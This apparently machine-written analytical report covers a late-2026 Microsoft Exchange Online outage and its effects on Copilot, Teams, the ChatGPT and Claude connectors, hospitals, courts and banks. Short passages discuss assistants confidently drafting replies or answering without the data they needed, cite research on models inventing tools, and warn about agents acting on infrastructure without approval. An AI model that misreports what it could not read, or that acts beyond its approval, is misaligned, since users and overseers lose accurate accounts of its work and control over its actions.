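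In *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026), Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that a company declaring a code red freezes unrelated engineering projects and puts all available teams on the problem. The declaration has no direct effect on customers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Code Red* (2026), published on 2 December, calls it an internal priority and not a guarantee, and advises readers to keep a backup plan.

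The most specific goal in the memos is to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour. November's outage lasted almost 24 hours. To meet that goal, Microsoft would have had to resolve it by 17:20, an hour after its official start. That was before complaints on Downdetector began to climb and 34 minutes before Microsoft's first public notice about Exchange Online. Even if the hour began with that notice, engineers would have had six minutes left when they started to spread connections more widely.

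The way Microsoft ended this outage therefore takes too long to meet a one-hour target. Installing the update and returning the servers to service took nearly nine hours, even after the engineers knew what to install. To meet the target in a similar case, Microsoft would have to stop the failure before it spread, or restore service while the defect was still present by shedding enough traffic early and readmitting it as servers returned. Both approaches require automatic systems that act within minutes without repeating the mistake of sending a failed server's work to another vulnerable one.

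The target is still useful for choosing what to build, because it favours containment over faster repairs. It deserves caution as a prediction, because a system that sheds traffic within minutes will sometimes do so unnecessarily, and a wrongly blocked connection is also a failure.

### AI agents in diagnosis

Part of Microsoft's plan is to use more AI agents to help engineers search diagnostic data and find the cause of a failure. An agent can read several tracking systems and thousands of messages much faster than a person, so it might have detected sooner that the newest machines were the most vulnerable.

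It can do so only if it has access to the data, so Microsoft will have to connect its scattered tracking systems. That work would help human engineers even if the agents performed poorly. The agents also need to run on systems that do not depend on the service they are diagnosing. An assistant that got its information through the Exchange Online gateway would have been little help on 12 November.

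Landymore is sceptical of the plan, citing serious incidents at Meta and Amazon after AI agents malfunctioned or people used them recklessly. The risk depends on what Microsoft lets the agents do. If an agent only suggests a cause, a wrong suggestion can waste time, but an engineer can check it against the data. An agent allowed to reroute traffic or restart servers could make an outage worse in seconds. The ordinary automatic controls that spread this failure could do the same, and they involved no known AI. The one-hour target will put pressure on Microsoft to let agents act without waiting for approval.

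### What the repairs would change

The table lists measures Microsoft took during the outage, one it promised in the final report, and the plans in the memos.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the gateway code to its earlier state | The defect that made busy servers hang | 13 November 2026 | Done |
| Keep trying to deliver queued mail for 48 hours instead of 24 | Delayed messages expiring | During the outage | Done |
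| Improve automatic outage notices | A late first warning to customers | End of 2026 | Promised in the final report |
| Contain failures more quickly | Failures spreading between servers and regions | Reported 24 November 2026 | Code Red plan |
| Give engineers a clearer view of an incident | Scattered diagnostic data | Reported 24 November 2026 | Code Red plan |
| Use more AI agents in diagnosis | Slow identification of the cause | Reported 24 November 2026 | Code Red plan |
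| Resolve worldwide incidents within an hour | Slow recovery | Reported 24 November 2026 | Code Red goal |

Only the corrected code would have prevented this outage. It removes one defect but does not protect against others, which could be in different software with different triggers. Load tests with realistic traffic on the most powerful servers would do more to catch a similar mistake before it reached customers.

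Faster containment would have reduced the damage the most. Kelly Yeh, whose company Phalanx Technology Group sells and supports Microsoft products, told Millward that failover should have protected customers. That is a reasonable expectation, but failover was running, and it spread the overload from one server to the next. Microsoft needs to limit how much traffic an overloaded group of servers can pass on.

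AI agents and clearer diagnostic data would have shortened the outage, though how much depends on how much of the first 15 hours was spent on diagnosis. They would have done little to shorten the nearly nine hours that followed.

Better notices would have let customers switch to other ways of communicating sooner. The final report acknowledges that the first notice came about 20 minutes after widespread impact began, according to Slashdot. The first public notice about Exchange Online came an hour and 34 minutes after the official start of the outage. The two figures agree if Microsoft dates the widespread impact to around 17:34, when complaints were rising quickly, but it may instead be counting an earlier notice to customers' administrators. If the first explanation is right, the servers were failing for more than an hour before most users noticed, and an automatic warning could have gone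 out in that time.

The better notices are due within weeks, but other repairs will take much longer. 365Fanatic notes that the next steps in the final report run into 2027 and that some have no date yet.

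## Copilot, Teams and other Microsoft services that depend on Exchange Online

Many Microsoft products fetch mail, calendars or tasks from Exchange Online, so they lost some functions when most users could not reach their mailboxes. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot cannot summarise a message it cannot retrieve, and Teams cannot show a calendar held in an unreachable mailbox. Most of these products still stayed largely online, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, which Buckley (2026) cites in *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage*.

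In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names 13 affected services besides Exchange Online: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Teams; the file services OneDrive and SharePoint; the security and administration products Defender, Intune and Purview; the task lists To Do and Planner; the data and app-building tools Power BI, Fabric and Power Apps; and Universal Print. Buckley took the same 13 from the preliminary report. In its title for the incident across the suite, Microsoft wrote that users "may be unable to access or perform several actions", which could mean anything from one missing function to a complete loss of access, so a listed service did not necessarily stop.

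### How Copilot answers a question about email

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to "summarise this morning's messages from the finance team". A large language model, a program that generates text, writes the answer. Microsoft does not train this model on customers' mail, so Copilot has to find the messages and add their text to the request each time. The table is based on Microsoft's general documentation of how Copilot works.

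| Step | What happens | Needs Exchange Online? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | The employee signs in and types the request, and the app sends it to the Copilot service | No |
| 2. Interpretation | Copilot turns the request into a search for mail from members of the finance team since this morning | No; the company directory is a separate service |
| 3. Permission check | Copilot uses the employee's own access rights, so it cannot return a message the employee could not open | Partly; Exchange Online holds the permissions for each mailbox |
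| 4. Retrieval | Copilot requests the messages through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft 365 data | Yes |
| 5. Answer | The language model receives the request with the text of the messages and writes a summary | No |
| 6. Links and record | The answer links to the original messages, and Copilot saves a record of the conversation in a hidden mailbox folder | Yes |

During the outage, a request like this was most likely to fail at retrieval. 365Fanatic reported that the REST API, which software uses to request mail, was among the failed routes to the mailbox, and that search was degraded. Copilot needs search to find the finance team's messages and access to the mailbox to read them. Messages that had already arrived were still in the mailbox, but the gateway servers in front of it were not responding.

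Some employees could still read mail that Copilot could not fetch. The older desktop version of Outlook normally keeps a copy of recent messages on the computer, while Copilot runs in Microsoft's data centres and fetches messages from Exchange Online. An employee with a local copy could paste the text into Copilot and ask for a summary, so Copilot would not need to fetch the message.

An incomplete answer can do more harm than an error message. Suppose the finance team sent 12 messages that morning and eight are delayed. Copilot can summarise the four that arrived, but nothing in the mailbox shows that more are coming. If one of the missing messages corrects a payment amount, the summary will give the old amount. This risk continued after the official end of the outage, while Microsoft cleared the delayed mail. York University's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation* (2026), a notice posted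 on 13 November, warned staff and students to expect delayed email even though services were recovering.

### Which Copilot functions were at risk

Copilot's problems were mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange Online, as Office Watch explained from the preliminary report. Judging by how Copilot works, these include:

- summarising or searching email
- drafting a reply to a message in the mailbox
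- preparing for the day's meetings from the calendar
- finding a time when several colleagues are free.

Copilot requests that didn't need mailbox data, such as rewriting a paragraph or answering a general question, were much more likely to work. So were requests to summarise a Word document in OneDrive, because Microsoft could move OneDrive's traffic to another gateway.

Broader questions are harder to classify. To answer "What did we agree with the supplier?", Copilot may search mail, chats and files. If it couldn't reach the mail, it could still produce a reasonable answer from the chats and files, but might leave out an email in which the supplier changed the price.

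### Consumer Copilot and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for products outside its business suite. Consumer Copilot, an assistant for people with personal accounts, answers mainly from its language model and the web. GitHub Copilot helps programmers write software, drawing on the code in their editor and in projects on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code.

Microsoft's final report does not list either product among the affected services, but the list covers only Microsoft 365, so their absence is weak evidence that they were unaffected. Stronger evidence is that neither needs a work mailbox for its main function.

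Consumer Copilot could have given incomplete answers about recent mail during the outage, because users can let it search their personal Outlook mail and some messages to personal mailboxes arrived late. This is an inference from how the product works, not a reported failure. The roughly 6,000 Downdetector complaints about Copilot don't show whether the consumer version was affected, because Millward gives one total for all the products with that name.

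### Teams calendars, chats and meetings

Teams chats and meetings worked for most people through most of the outage. Buckley says this was because Microsoft could move Teams off the faulty gateway, which Teams had shared with Exchange Online since 01:07 UTC on Thursday. Teams also has its own systems for chat and live audio and video, so people can keep talking even when their mailboxes are unreachable.

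Moving the traffic could not restore the calendar, because Exchange Online stores the calendar data. Microsoft's *Update Exchange Web Services (EWS) allow list configuration for calendar*, a notice to administrators, confirms this. It describes a change planned for August 2026 that lets the Teams mobile app read the calendar directly from Exchange Online in some cases, instead of through an intermediate Teams service, though the app needs the mailbox either way.

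Employees might therefore have been able to join a Teams meeting but had trouble finding the link, which people usually get from the calendar or the emailed invitation. Exchange Online holds both. People can also join from the meeting's chat in Teams, or a colleague can call them directly. Scheduling a new meeting was harder, because Teams has to write it to the calendar and send invitations by email. Teams also normally keeps voicemail in the mailbox and uses the calendar to show when someone is in a meeting.

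Teams chats and meetings did not work for some users. Teams connections went through the same failing servers as email until Microsoft moved the traffic. The separate Teams incident that morning had also affected users in North America.

### Headlines about Teams and Copilot

Teams and Copilot were partly disrupted, but several headlines made them sound as badly affected as email, including AppleInsider's *Outlook, Teams, Copilot, and more are inaccessible for millions* (2026). Gupta described Teams and Copilot as "down for nearly 10 hours", and Windows Central wrote that the outage knocked Outlook, Teams and Microsoft 365 "offline for 24 hours". Such wording fits Exchange Online, which most users could not reach.

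The articles themselves were often more careful than their headlines, which presented a possible problem as a complete failure. Gupta listed Teams and Copilot among the services "potentially affected", and Millward wrote that the outage "appears to impact" them, although the article's search-engine summary said they "went down". During an outage, a status notice may name every service that could have trouble. York University made that uncertainty clear by heading its list "Services potentially impacted".

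Similar wording still appeared after the final report. 365Fanatic introduces its summary by saying that Exchange Online and a "long list" of other services were "unreachable for many customers" for almost a full day. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Teams meetings worked for most people.

Microsoft was describing its own products when it called them "largely online", so independent evidence is useful. At their peaks, Downdetector complaints about Outlook outnumbered those about Teams by about 26 to one. Many organisations get both products in the same subscription, so a difference in popularity is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, some people who had trouble with both may have reported only Outlook, so the ratio may understate the problems with Teams.

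### Security and administration products

Microsoft had already named Defender, its family of security products, in the preliminary report. The final report added details about what went wrong with Defender's email protection, according to the article excerpted by Slashdot.

One affected feature was zero-hour auto purge, which removes malicious messages after delivery. A new scam may pass the first check because nobody has identified it yet. Once Microsoft learns that the message is dangerous, the feature removes the copies already in mailboxes. During the outage, the purge ran late because it could not get updated information about threats, so harmful messages could stay in mailboxes longer than usual.

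The outage also reduced the danger, since most people could not open their mail. The risk was higher for people with intermittent access and those who regained access before the removal feature had caught up, because a harmful message could reach them before the feature removed it.

People also had trouble opening web addresses protected by Safe Links, which checks an address when someone clicks on it. Depending on their organisation's settings, some could choose "Skip verification" to continue without the check. This is convenient for a familiar site but risky for a link in an unexpected email. If an organisation does not allow skipping, its staff may be unable to open a harmless page they need.

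The likely effects on Purview and Intune follow from what the products do. Purview helps organisations keep and search records, for example when a court requires old emails. Searching mailboxes requires Exchange Online, so an investigator might have had to wait or work from incomplete results. Intune manages an organisation's phones and computers. An administrator could use it to send email settings to a new phone, but the phone could not collect mail until Exchange Online responded.

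### Exchange Online as a shared dependency

Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 administration, headed one section of his article on the outage "Exchange Online is at the Core of Microsoft 365". The list of affected services supports that description. To Do, for example, is a separate app for personal task lists, but it stores tasks in the user's mailbox.

The table lists the effects on the 13 services. "Inferred" means that Microsoft lists the service as affected and the effect follows from how the service normally uses email or a mailbox.

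| Service | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Trouble mostly in functions that use Exchange Online; missing mail could make answers incomplete | Trouble reported; incomplete answers inferred |
| Teams | Chats and meetings worked for most people; calendars were at risk | Chats and meetings reported; calendars inferred |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | Microsoft could move file traffic to another gateway; emailed sharing notices could be late | Traffic reported; notices inferred |
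| Defender | Late removal of malicious mail and trouble opening protected links | Reported |
| Purview | Slow or incomplete mailbox searches | Inferred |
| Intune | Managed devices unable to collect mail | Inferred |
| To Do | Tasks missing or out of date | Inferred |
| Planner (team task lists) | Late email reminders | Inferred |
| Power Apps (custom business apps) | Errors in apps that send mail or read calendars | Inferred |
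| Power BI and Fabric (data analysis) | Late emailed reports and alerts | Inferred |
| Universal Print (printing through the cloud) | Unclear | Listed as affected |

These services can depend on Exchange Online because they use the same gateway or because they need data from the mailbox. Microsoft kept Teams meetings running by moving Teams traffic off the failing gateway, but the calendar was still in Exchange Online, behind that gateway. Universal Print has no obvious need for a mailbox, so it may be on the list because it uses the gateway.

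Storing so much in the mailbox lets an organisation apply one set of permissions and one rule for deleting old material, and lets Copilot search mail and appointments together. Microsoft could make Copilot less dependent on Exchange Online by keeping a second copy of recent mail elsewhere. The copy would need the same protection as the original, and Microsoft would have to apply every deletion and change of permissions to both, or Copilot could reveal a message that the employee should no longer see. During an outage, Copilot could still summarise only the mail that had arrived before the copy stopped updating.

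## ChatGPT and Claude: failures in the Microsoft 365 connectors

The Microsoft 365 connectors in ChatGPT and Claude failed during the outage, so neither assistant could reliably read a user's Microsoft mail or calendar. There is no evidence that the outage affected the language models that write the assistants' answers. Users who could open an email another way could still paste it into ChatGPT and ask for a reply. This also worked in Claude for most of the outage, although Claude had separate sign-in and performance problems on 13 November.

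### What the two companies reported

Anthropic posted the earliest notice at 17:52 UTC on 12 November, in *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026). The company warned that requests for mail, calendars, Teams chats and SharePoint files might fail, and that users might be unable to set up new connections. Microsoft published its first public notice about Exchange Online two minutes later. This doesn't prove that Anthropic detected the failure first, because companies often investigate a problem before announcing it.

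OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) has the same title and gives the time as 1:29 PM, without a time zone. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History*, a collection of OpenAI's status updates, lists the notice at 18:29 UTC, so the original time was US Eastern. The identifier in the notice's web address also encodes a creation time of 18:29 UTC. OpenAI therefore posted 37 minutes after Anthropic. Anyone who took 1:29 PM as UTC would conclude that ChatGPT's connector failed almost three hours before the outage began.

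| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Official start of the Exchange Online failure |
| 17:52 | Anthropic reports errors in Claude's connector |
| 17:54 | Microsoft issues its first notice about Exchange Online |
| 18:29 | OpenAI reports errors in ChatGPT's connector |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Official end of the impact |
| 16:20 | OpenAI reports signs of recovery |
| 14 November, 00:18 | OpenAI marks its incident resolved |
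| 04:15 | Microsoft declares the outage resolved |

Anthropic later gave a more definite account, saying that most requests for mail, calendar and search were failing as of 22:00 UTC on Thursday (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show*). It blamed Microsoft's incident and added that Claude for Outlook, a separate product, was also affected. Anthropic no longer listed SharePoint and Teams chats, which it had named in its first notice, possibly because Microsoft had moved those two services to other gateways.

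OpenAI was less specific and had not named a cause by midday on Friday, according to Europa Press' *ChatGPT y Claude presentan problemas para conectarse con Microsoft 365* (2026). But the timing of the recovery leaves little doubt that Microsoft's outage was the cause, since OpenAI reported improvement ten minutes after that outage officially ended. OpenAI kept its incident open for 29 hours 49 minutes and spent the last eight hours checking that the recovery held. Claude's connector needed the same mailboxes, so it probably began to recover at about the same time.

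### Whether the models failed

OpenAI listed only one affected part of ChatGPT, "Connectors/Apps". It reported no problems with conversations or models during the outage. Its other notices in that period were about a feature called Sites, which could not publish, and late cost data for business customers. Some of OpenAI's image models had produced errors on Thursday morning, but that incident ended almost seven hours before Microsoft's began.

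Anthropic reported two incidents affecting Claude on Friday. It began investigating sign-in failures at 09:58 UTC, according to *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026). It had installed a fix by 11:05 and later marked the incident resolved (Kapoor, 2026, *Claude AI outage resolved*). At 13:09 it reported degraded performance in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026). Other companies' software uses Claude's models through the API, so this second incident could have involved the models themselves.

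Only the date connects either incident to Microsoft. The sign-in trouble began more than 17 hours after Exchange Online failed, a long delay if the two had the same cause. Anthropic also listed the connector problem separately from the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Claude Login and Service Problems on Nov. 13* (2026), which cited Gulf News.

An unrelated Anthropic incident during a day-long outage is unsurprising. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* lists 166 incidents between 18 March and mid-October 2026, more than five a week. Some of these affected only a connector. On 20 August, for example, Claude's Google connectors produced errors for 28 minutes, and Anthropic wrote, "Core functionality is not affected."

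Mawson wrote that the Microsoft outage had triggered "intermittent failures" in Claude and ChatGPT. The connectors did fail intermittently, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the assistants stopped answering.

### How a connector works

An assistant needs several separate systems to answer a question about a user's mail:

1. **Authorisation.** The user signs in to Microsoft and approves certain permissions, such as reading mail. In an organisation, an administrator may have to allow the connector first. Microsoft then issues a token, a temporary digital pass, so the assistant never receives the user's password.
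2. **Tool call.** The model has a list of tools and a description of each. If a question calls for mail, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a sender and a date. It cannot open the mailbox itself.
3. **Request.** The connector turns the tool call into a request to Microsoft Graph and attaches the token. Graph requests the messages from Exchange Online.
4. **Returned data.** The connector receives the messages or an error. If neither arrives within a set time, it gives up, which is called a timeout.
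5. **Answer.** The assistant's software adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses it to write a reply.

Copilot follows a similar path inside Microsoft's data centres. Outside companies often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI programs to other systems. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector uses MCP, according to Briefly's *Anthropic connects Claude to Microsoft Teams, Outlook, and OneDrive*, a summary of news coverage of the launch. Some of ChatGPT's connectors also used it by September 2025, when OpenAI mentioned them in *Increased errors while using Connectors in ChatGPT* (2025). A common standard makes connectors easier to build, but they still can't retrieve mail when the mail server doesn't respond.

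In November, the connection between Graph and the mailbox failed, so most requests for mail never reached a working server. Users' permissions were still valid, and the models could still write tool calls.

Authorisation can also fail by itself. On 23 October 2026, some ChatGPT users could not connect a new app or renew an existing connection for 50 minutes, because part of the sign-in process was unavailable. The two kinds of failure can look alike to users. *Common errors*, an unofficial troubleshooting guide to Claude's connector, advises administrators to check for a missing permission when one service, such as Outlook, returns errors or incomplete results. Following this advice, which is normally sensible, would have wasted time during the outage. A user who disconnected Claude to start again might also have been unable to reconnect.

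### What the connectors can read and change

When Anthropic launched its connector, Claude could search SharePoint and OneDrive documents and read Outlook email threads, according to Briefly. The permissions named in *Common errors* are all read-only and cover mail, chats, files and sites. With only those permissions, an assistant can write a reply in its own window, but the user has to copy it into Outlook and send it.

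Some ChatGPT connectors can also change data in the connected service, through what are called write actions. In April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a fault had switched these actions off for some organisations and told administrators how to restore them. Pingoru's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026) preserves the notice. Companies that use ChatGPT may therefore have given it different levels of access to their data.

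A failed request during an outage leaves a read-only assistant without information, but if the assistant can also write, the user may be unsure whether it has sent a message.

### One task during the outage

Suppose a client emails an employee to propose a meeting on Tuesday at 2 p.m. The employee asks an assistant to find the client's latest email, check the calendar for that time, and draft a reply.

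| Step | On a normal day | With the mailbox unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest email | The connector returns the client's message | The request fails or times out |
| Check the calendar | The employee is free at 2 p.m. on Tuesday | The assistant does not know which time to check, and the calendar is unreachable too |
| Draft a reply | The model accepts the proposed time | The model can still write, but has no facts to write from |

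The task fails at the first step, when the assistant can't read the client's message, but the model can still easily write a polite email that thanks the client and agrees to a meeting. The employee might send it without noticing the failure.

A good assistant would tell the employee what it couldn't read before offering help: "I couldn't reach your mailbox, so I haven't read the client's latest email or checked your calendar. If you paste the email here, I can draft a reply that leaves the time open."

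Partial failures are harder to handle. If the mail search works but the calendar request times out, poorly written software may pass the model an empty list. An empty list normally means the employee has no appointments, so the assistant may accept a meeting that clashes with another. The connector should return an explicit error, and the assistant should treat the employee's availability as unknown.

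Like Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude could rely on an outdated email if the client's newest one was still in the backlog. They could at least report the date of the message they used and warn that mail was arriving late.

### Research on missing sources and failed tools

OpenAI tested a close equivalent of the missing email in 2025. For *Introducing GPT-5*, its researchers removed the images from image questions in a test called CharXiv. OpenAI's earlier model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models are now old, and a missing image is not quite the same as a failed connector, so these percentages do not predict how ChatGPT behaved in November 2026.

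Training models to reason better can make the problem worse. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Chenlong Yin and colleagues gave models tasks for which the necessary tool was missing or only irrelevant tools were available. A model failed if it invented a tool or used an irrelevant one. As the researchers trained the models to reason better, the models scored higher on ordinary tasks but also invented tools more often. A likely explanation is that such training rewards finishing a task and gives too little credit for recognising that it is impossible.

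Other researchers break the tools deliberately. In *PALADIN* (2025), Sri Vatsa Vuddanti and colleagues introduced timeouts, error messages and inconsistent results, and trained models on more than 50,000 examples of recovering from such failures. The recovery rate rose from about 33% to about 90%, which suggests that models handle failures poorly largely because they are trained mainly on tasks in which every tool works.

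*ReliabilityBench* (2026), by Aayush Gupta, covers 1,280 test runs with two models, on tasks that include scheduling and customer support. Changing how a task was presented, without changing its meaning, cut the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta also introduced faults into the tools and found that the most damaging were rate limits, which make a service refuse requests from a program that has sent too many. When Microsoft blocked traffic during the outage, connectors would have received similar refusals from a service that was partly working.

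These studies of broken tools mostly reward an agent for completing its task despite the fault. That suits a timeout of a few seconds, when waiting and retrying often works. In an outage of almost 24 hours, there may be no working way to reach the mailbox, and an agent trained to persist could keep trying or substitute a worse source. It would do better to stop and explain the problem, so a test for long outages would have to count an accurate report of failure as a success.

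### When a retry repeats an action

Repeating a request to read mail is usually safe, but repeating a request to send it may send the message twice. After a timeout, the assistant cannot tell whether the request never reached the server or the server accepted the message and only the confirmation was lost.

Suppose 1,000 attempts to send an email time out, but the server had accepted 300 of them. If the assistants repeat all 1,000 and the repeats succeed, 300 recipients get the message twice, whereas 700 get nothing if the assistants repeat none. A second copy of a meeting reply is a nuisance, but a supplier's system that creates an order from each email could ship the goods twice.

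Programmers avoid this by making an action idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Microsoft Graph lets software attach its own identifier to a new appointment, so the server can recognise a repeated request and create only one appointment. For email, a program can save a draft and then send it. If the first attempt to send it worked, a second will normally fail because the draft is gone. MCP also lets developers label a tool as safe to repeat, but the label is only a hint and may be wrong.

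In *Atomix* (2026), Bardia Mohammadi and colleagues propose a more general remedy, software that delays an agent's actions, where possible, until it is safe to make them final. It records actions that cannot wait and tries to reverse them if the task fails. In tests with deliberate faults, agents that retried using this software completed more tasks. The method works less well for email because a sender cannot reliably recall a message that has left the organisation, so it is safer to hold the message until the user approves it.

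An assistant would normally check the user's sent mail to find out whether a message had been sent, but during the outage it had to reach that folder through the same failing servers. Microsoft was still delivering queued messages after the service recovered, so a message that seemed lost on Thursday could arrive on Saturday, after its replacement. Office Watch advised people to check that anything important they had sent on Thursday or Friday had arrived. An assistant with permission to send mail should record the attempt, tell the user that the result is uncertain, and check again before sending another copy.

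### Why a second assistant helps little

A company that pays for both ChatGPT and Claude can use one when the other fails, but this doesn't help when the mailbox they both need is unavailable.

Adding a second assistant can't make a task more reliable than the mailbox it needs. As a hypothetical example, suppose each assistant works 99.5% of the time, the mailbox works 99.0% of the time, and their failures are independent. With one assistant, the task succeeds 0.995 × 0.990 = 98.5% of the time. With two, either of which can do the task, both assistants fail together only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, but the task's success rate rises only to about 99.0% because it still needs the mailbox.

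| Arrangement | Task can be completed | Time lost in a 30-day month |
|---|---:|---:|
| One assistant, one mailbox | 98.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Two assistants, one mailbox | 99.0% | 7.2 hours |
| One assistant, two independent sources of the mail | 99.5% | 3.7 hours |
| Two assistants, two independent sources of the mail | 99.99% | 5 minutes |

The second assistant prevents about three and a half hours of downtime a month, and a third would prevent roughly another minute. A second source of the mail, also available 99.0% of the time, prevents twice as much downtime as the second assistant because the mail is available less often than the assistants are. The second source has to be independent of the first. A separate copy of the mail would qualify, though it might lack the client's latest email. Another program that reaches Exchange Online through the same gateway would not.

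Real failures are also less independent than the example assumes. If two assistants rent computers from the same cloud company, for instance, one fault could stop both.

Published uptime figures are a poor guide to how often such a task will work. Mawson cites an independent monitor that put OpenAI's availability at 98.31% over 90 days, with 20 incidents, while Pingoru counted 106 incidents in a 90-day period ending at about the same time. The two sites evidently count different things. OpenAI warns that its availability figures are totals across models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. A user who needs the Microsoft connector can lose a working day while ChatGPT overall appears to run almost normally.

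For example, an employee who could not sign in to Claude on the morning of Friday 13 November could have pasted a client's email into ChatGPT and asked it to draft a reply. But asking ChatGPT to find the email would probably also have failed, because its connector relied on the same Microsoft servers.

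## Governments, banks and other customers: what stopped and which backups worked

The outage slowed most organisations but did not stop their main work. Hospitals, courts, police forces, city governments and banks lost email and went back to telephones, paper and fax. The most serious documented effects were in Britain, where hospitals cancelled operations and courts postponed hearings. Backups worked if they did not go through Exchange Online. The outage has intensified a dispute about whether organisations should pay for a second supplier.

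### A working day in every time zone

Because the outage lasted almost 24 hours, it covered about eight office hours wherever a customer was. In Sydney, Tokyo and Singapore, it began in the early hours of Friday and lasted the whole working day. London offices working nine to five lost the last 40 minutes of Thursday and all of Friday except the last 50 minutes. In New York, it ran from 11:20 a.m. on Thursday to 11:10 a.m. on Friday, so staff had an evening to arrange substitutes.

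Asian offices had less time to prepare. CNA's *'Microsoft-sponsored holiday'* (2026) reported that workers in Singapore switched to other channels or put tasks off, and that students' exam preparation suffered. Some Japanese companies went back to their fax machines, according to Udinmwen's *Microsoft 365 outage forces Japanese workers back to fax machines* (2026). The article's summary says the outage "paralyzed" 78% of Japanese companies, but that word is too strong for companies that were still sending documents by fax.

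### Hospitals and pharmacies

Almost all NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other public health services in England, had email failures, and some medical staff resorted to paper records. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026), citing the medical journal BMJ, reports that hospitals also cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. Of the reported effects on the public, these cancellations come closest to demonstrated harm. They delayed treatment, but showing that anyone's health suffered would require evidence about the patients.

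Friday's statements were more reassuring. Rachel Harrison of the GMB trade union said the outage was having a serious impact on the health service but that emergency procedures appeared to be safe, according to CR Hoy's *Caída de Microsoft causa “grave impacto” en servicio de salud británico (sindicato)* (2026), a report by the AFP news agency. The NHS said its staff were working to keep critical services and appointments going. It did not claim in that statement that they had succeeded, so the statement is compatible with the later reports of cancellations.

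Pharmacies lost access to the NHS email system, which they use to reach GP practices and some patients, Marshall (2026) reported in *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage*. Pharmacists could still phone doctors with questions about prescriptions, but a call takes up two people's time at once. Many GPs, pharmacies and ambulance services asked patients not to email them, according to Lowden and Pye (2026) in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*. In Scotland, the outage hit at least 17 public bodies and disrupted both schools and health services, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted*.

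Other health systems reported milder effects. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, lost some of its email but said that "patient and resident care is not affected" (ABC News, *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026). Ireland's health service, the HSE, also had email problems but said on Friday that its services were "not impacted so far" (The Irish Times, *HSE services affected as global Microsoft outage hits Ireland*, 2026).

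These differences may come from how much each hospital does by email. Staff can carry on without their mailboxes if test results and operating lists are in a separate records system, but not if one department emails the operating list to another each morning.

### Courts, police and city governments

Breese reported that magistrates', Crown and civil courts in Britain cancelled or delayed hearings, including the trial in Manchester of nine men accused of rape. Even if a postponed trial resumes later, the wait is hard on the complainant, the defendants and the witnesses.

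The UK Supreme Court stopped receiving email but told the public that its online portal and contact forms worked normally. British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people to telephone. The court's forms may save entries in a database, which would keep working when email fails, while the police forms may email them to an officer's mailbox. An organisation can check whether its own forms depend on email before an outage by submitting one and tracing where it goes.

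BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists police emergency calls among the things the outage disrupted. That could mean anything from calls going unanswered to slower paperwork afterward, so it isn't evidence of harm by itself.

American cities mostly described delays. Austin, Texas, said on X that its employees "cannot receive or send emails at this time". The post's web address encodes its time, which was 9:48 p.m. in Austin on Thursday, more than 11 hours after the outage officially began. Baltimore said on Friday that city services were "operating normally" but that email was delayed. New York's emergency management department issued a broader warning that included online city services that rely on Microsoft systems.

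### Banks and trading desks

Bankers who exchange documents with clients had more trouble than traders. Traders and salespeople could use Bloomberg's chat service. *Bankers struck by Outlook outage* quotes a London banker who helps companies issue debt: "I am paralysed". Teams calls worked for some bankers, but they could not schedule new meetings, so one was dialling into existing meetings and hoping others would be there.

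After two firms agree on a price, sometimes by telephone, each checks the other's written record of the trade, called a confirmation, before money and securities change hands. The outage interrupted checks done by email and made extra work for the staff who complete trades, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

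Risk.net's *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading* (2026) describes how the outage particularly affected trading in structured notes, which are debts whose return depends on something else, such as a share index. Their terms vary from deal to deal, so each trade needs several documents, and these were stuck in outboxes.

If both firms' records of a trade agree, a late confirmation is just an inconvenience. But suppose a bank has bought €10 million of notes at 99.0% of face value and the seller has recorded 99.2%, a difference of €20,000. The firms would normally find the mistake within hours, but during the outage they might not have found it until the following week, after one of them had made other trades based on the wrong price.

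Traders turned to telephone calls, WhatsApp and fax, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft outage disrupts global financial markets and trading desks* (2026). The London bankers who spoke to Butcher were told not to use "unauthorised communication channels", which ruled out Gmail. Banks have good reason for this rule, because American regulators have fined them more than $2 billion since 2021 for failing to keep records of business that staff did on messaging apps. Banks therefore have to approve a backup channel, and arrange to record it, before an outage.

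Most of the large institutions that described their position to Reuters, including banks, trading firms and shipping companies, said their core systems were still running (Channel Africa, *Faxes, phones*, 2026). In its later article on the Code Red memos, Reuters wrote that the outage had disrupted airline communications, a much narrower problem than grounded aircraft.

### Telephones, text messages and pop-ups

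The telephone was the most widely used substitute, partly because it reaches people regardless of who provides their email. *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) points out that the outage also disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft customers. A company with its mail at Google could write to a supplier on Exchange Online, but the supplier could not read the message.

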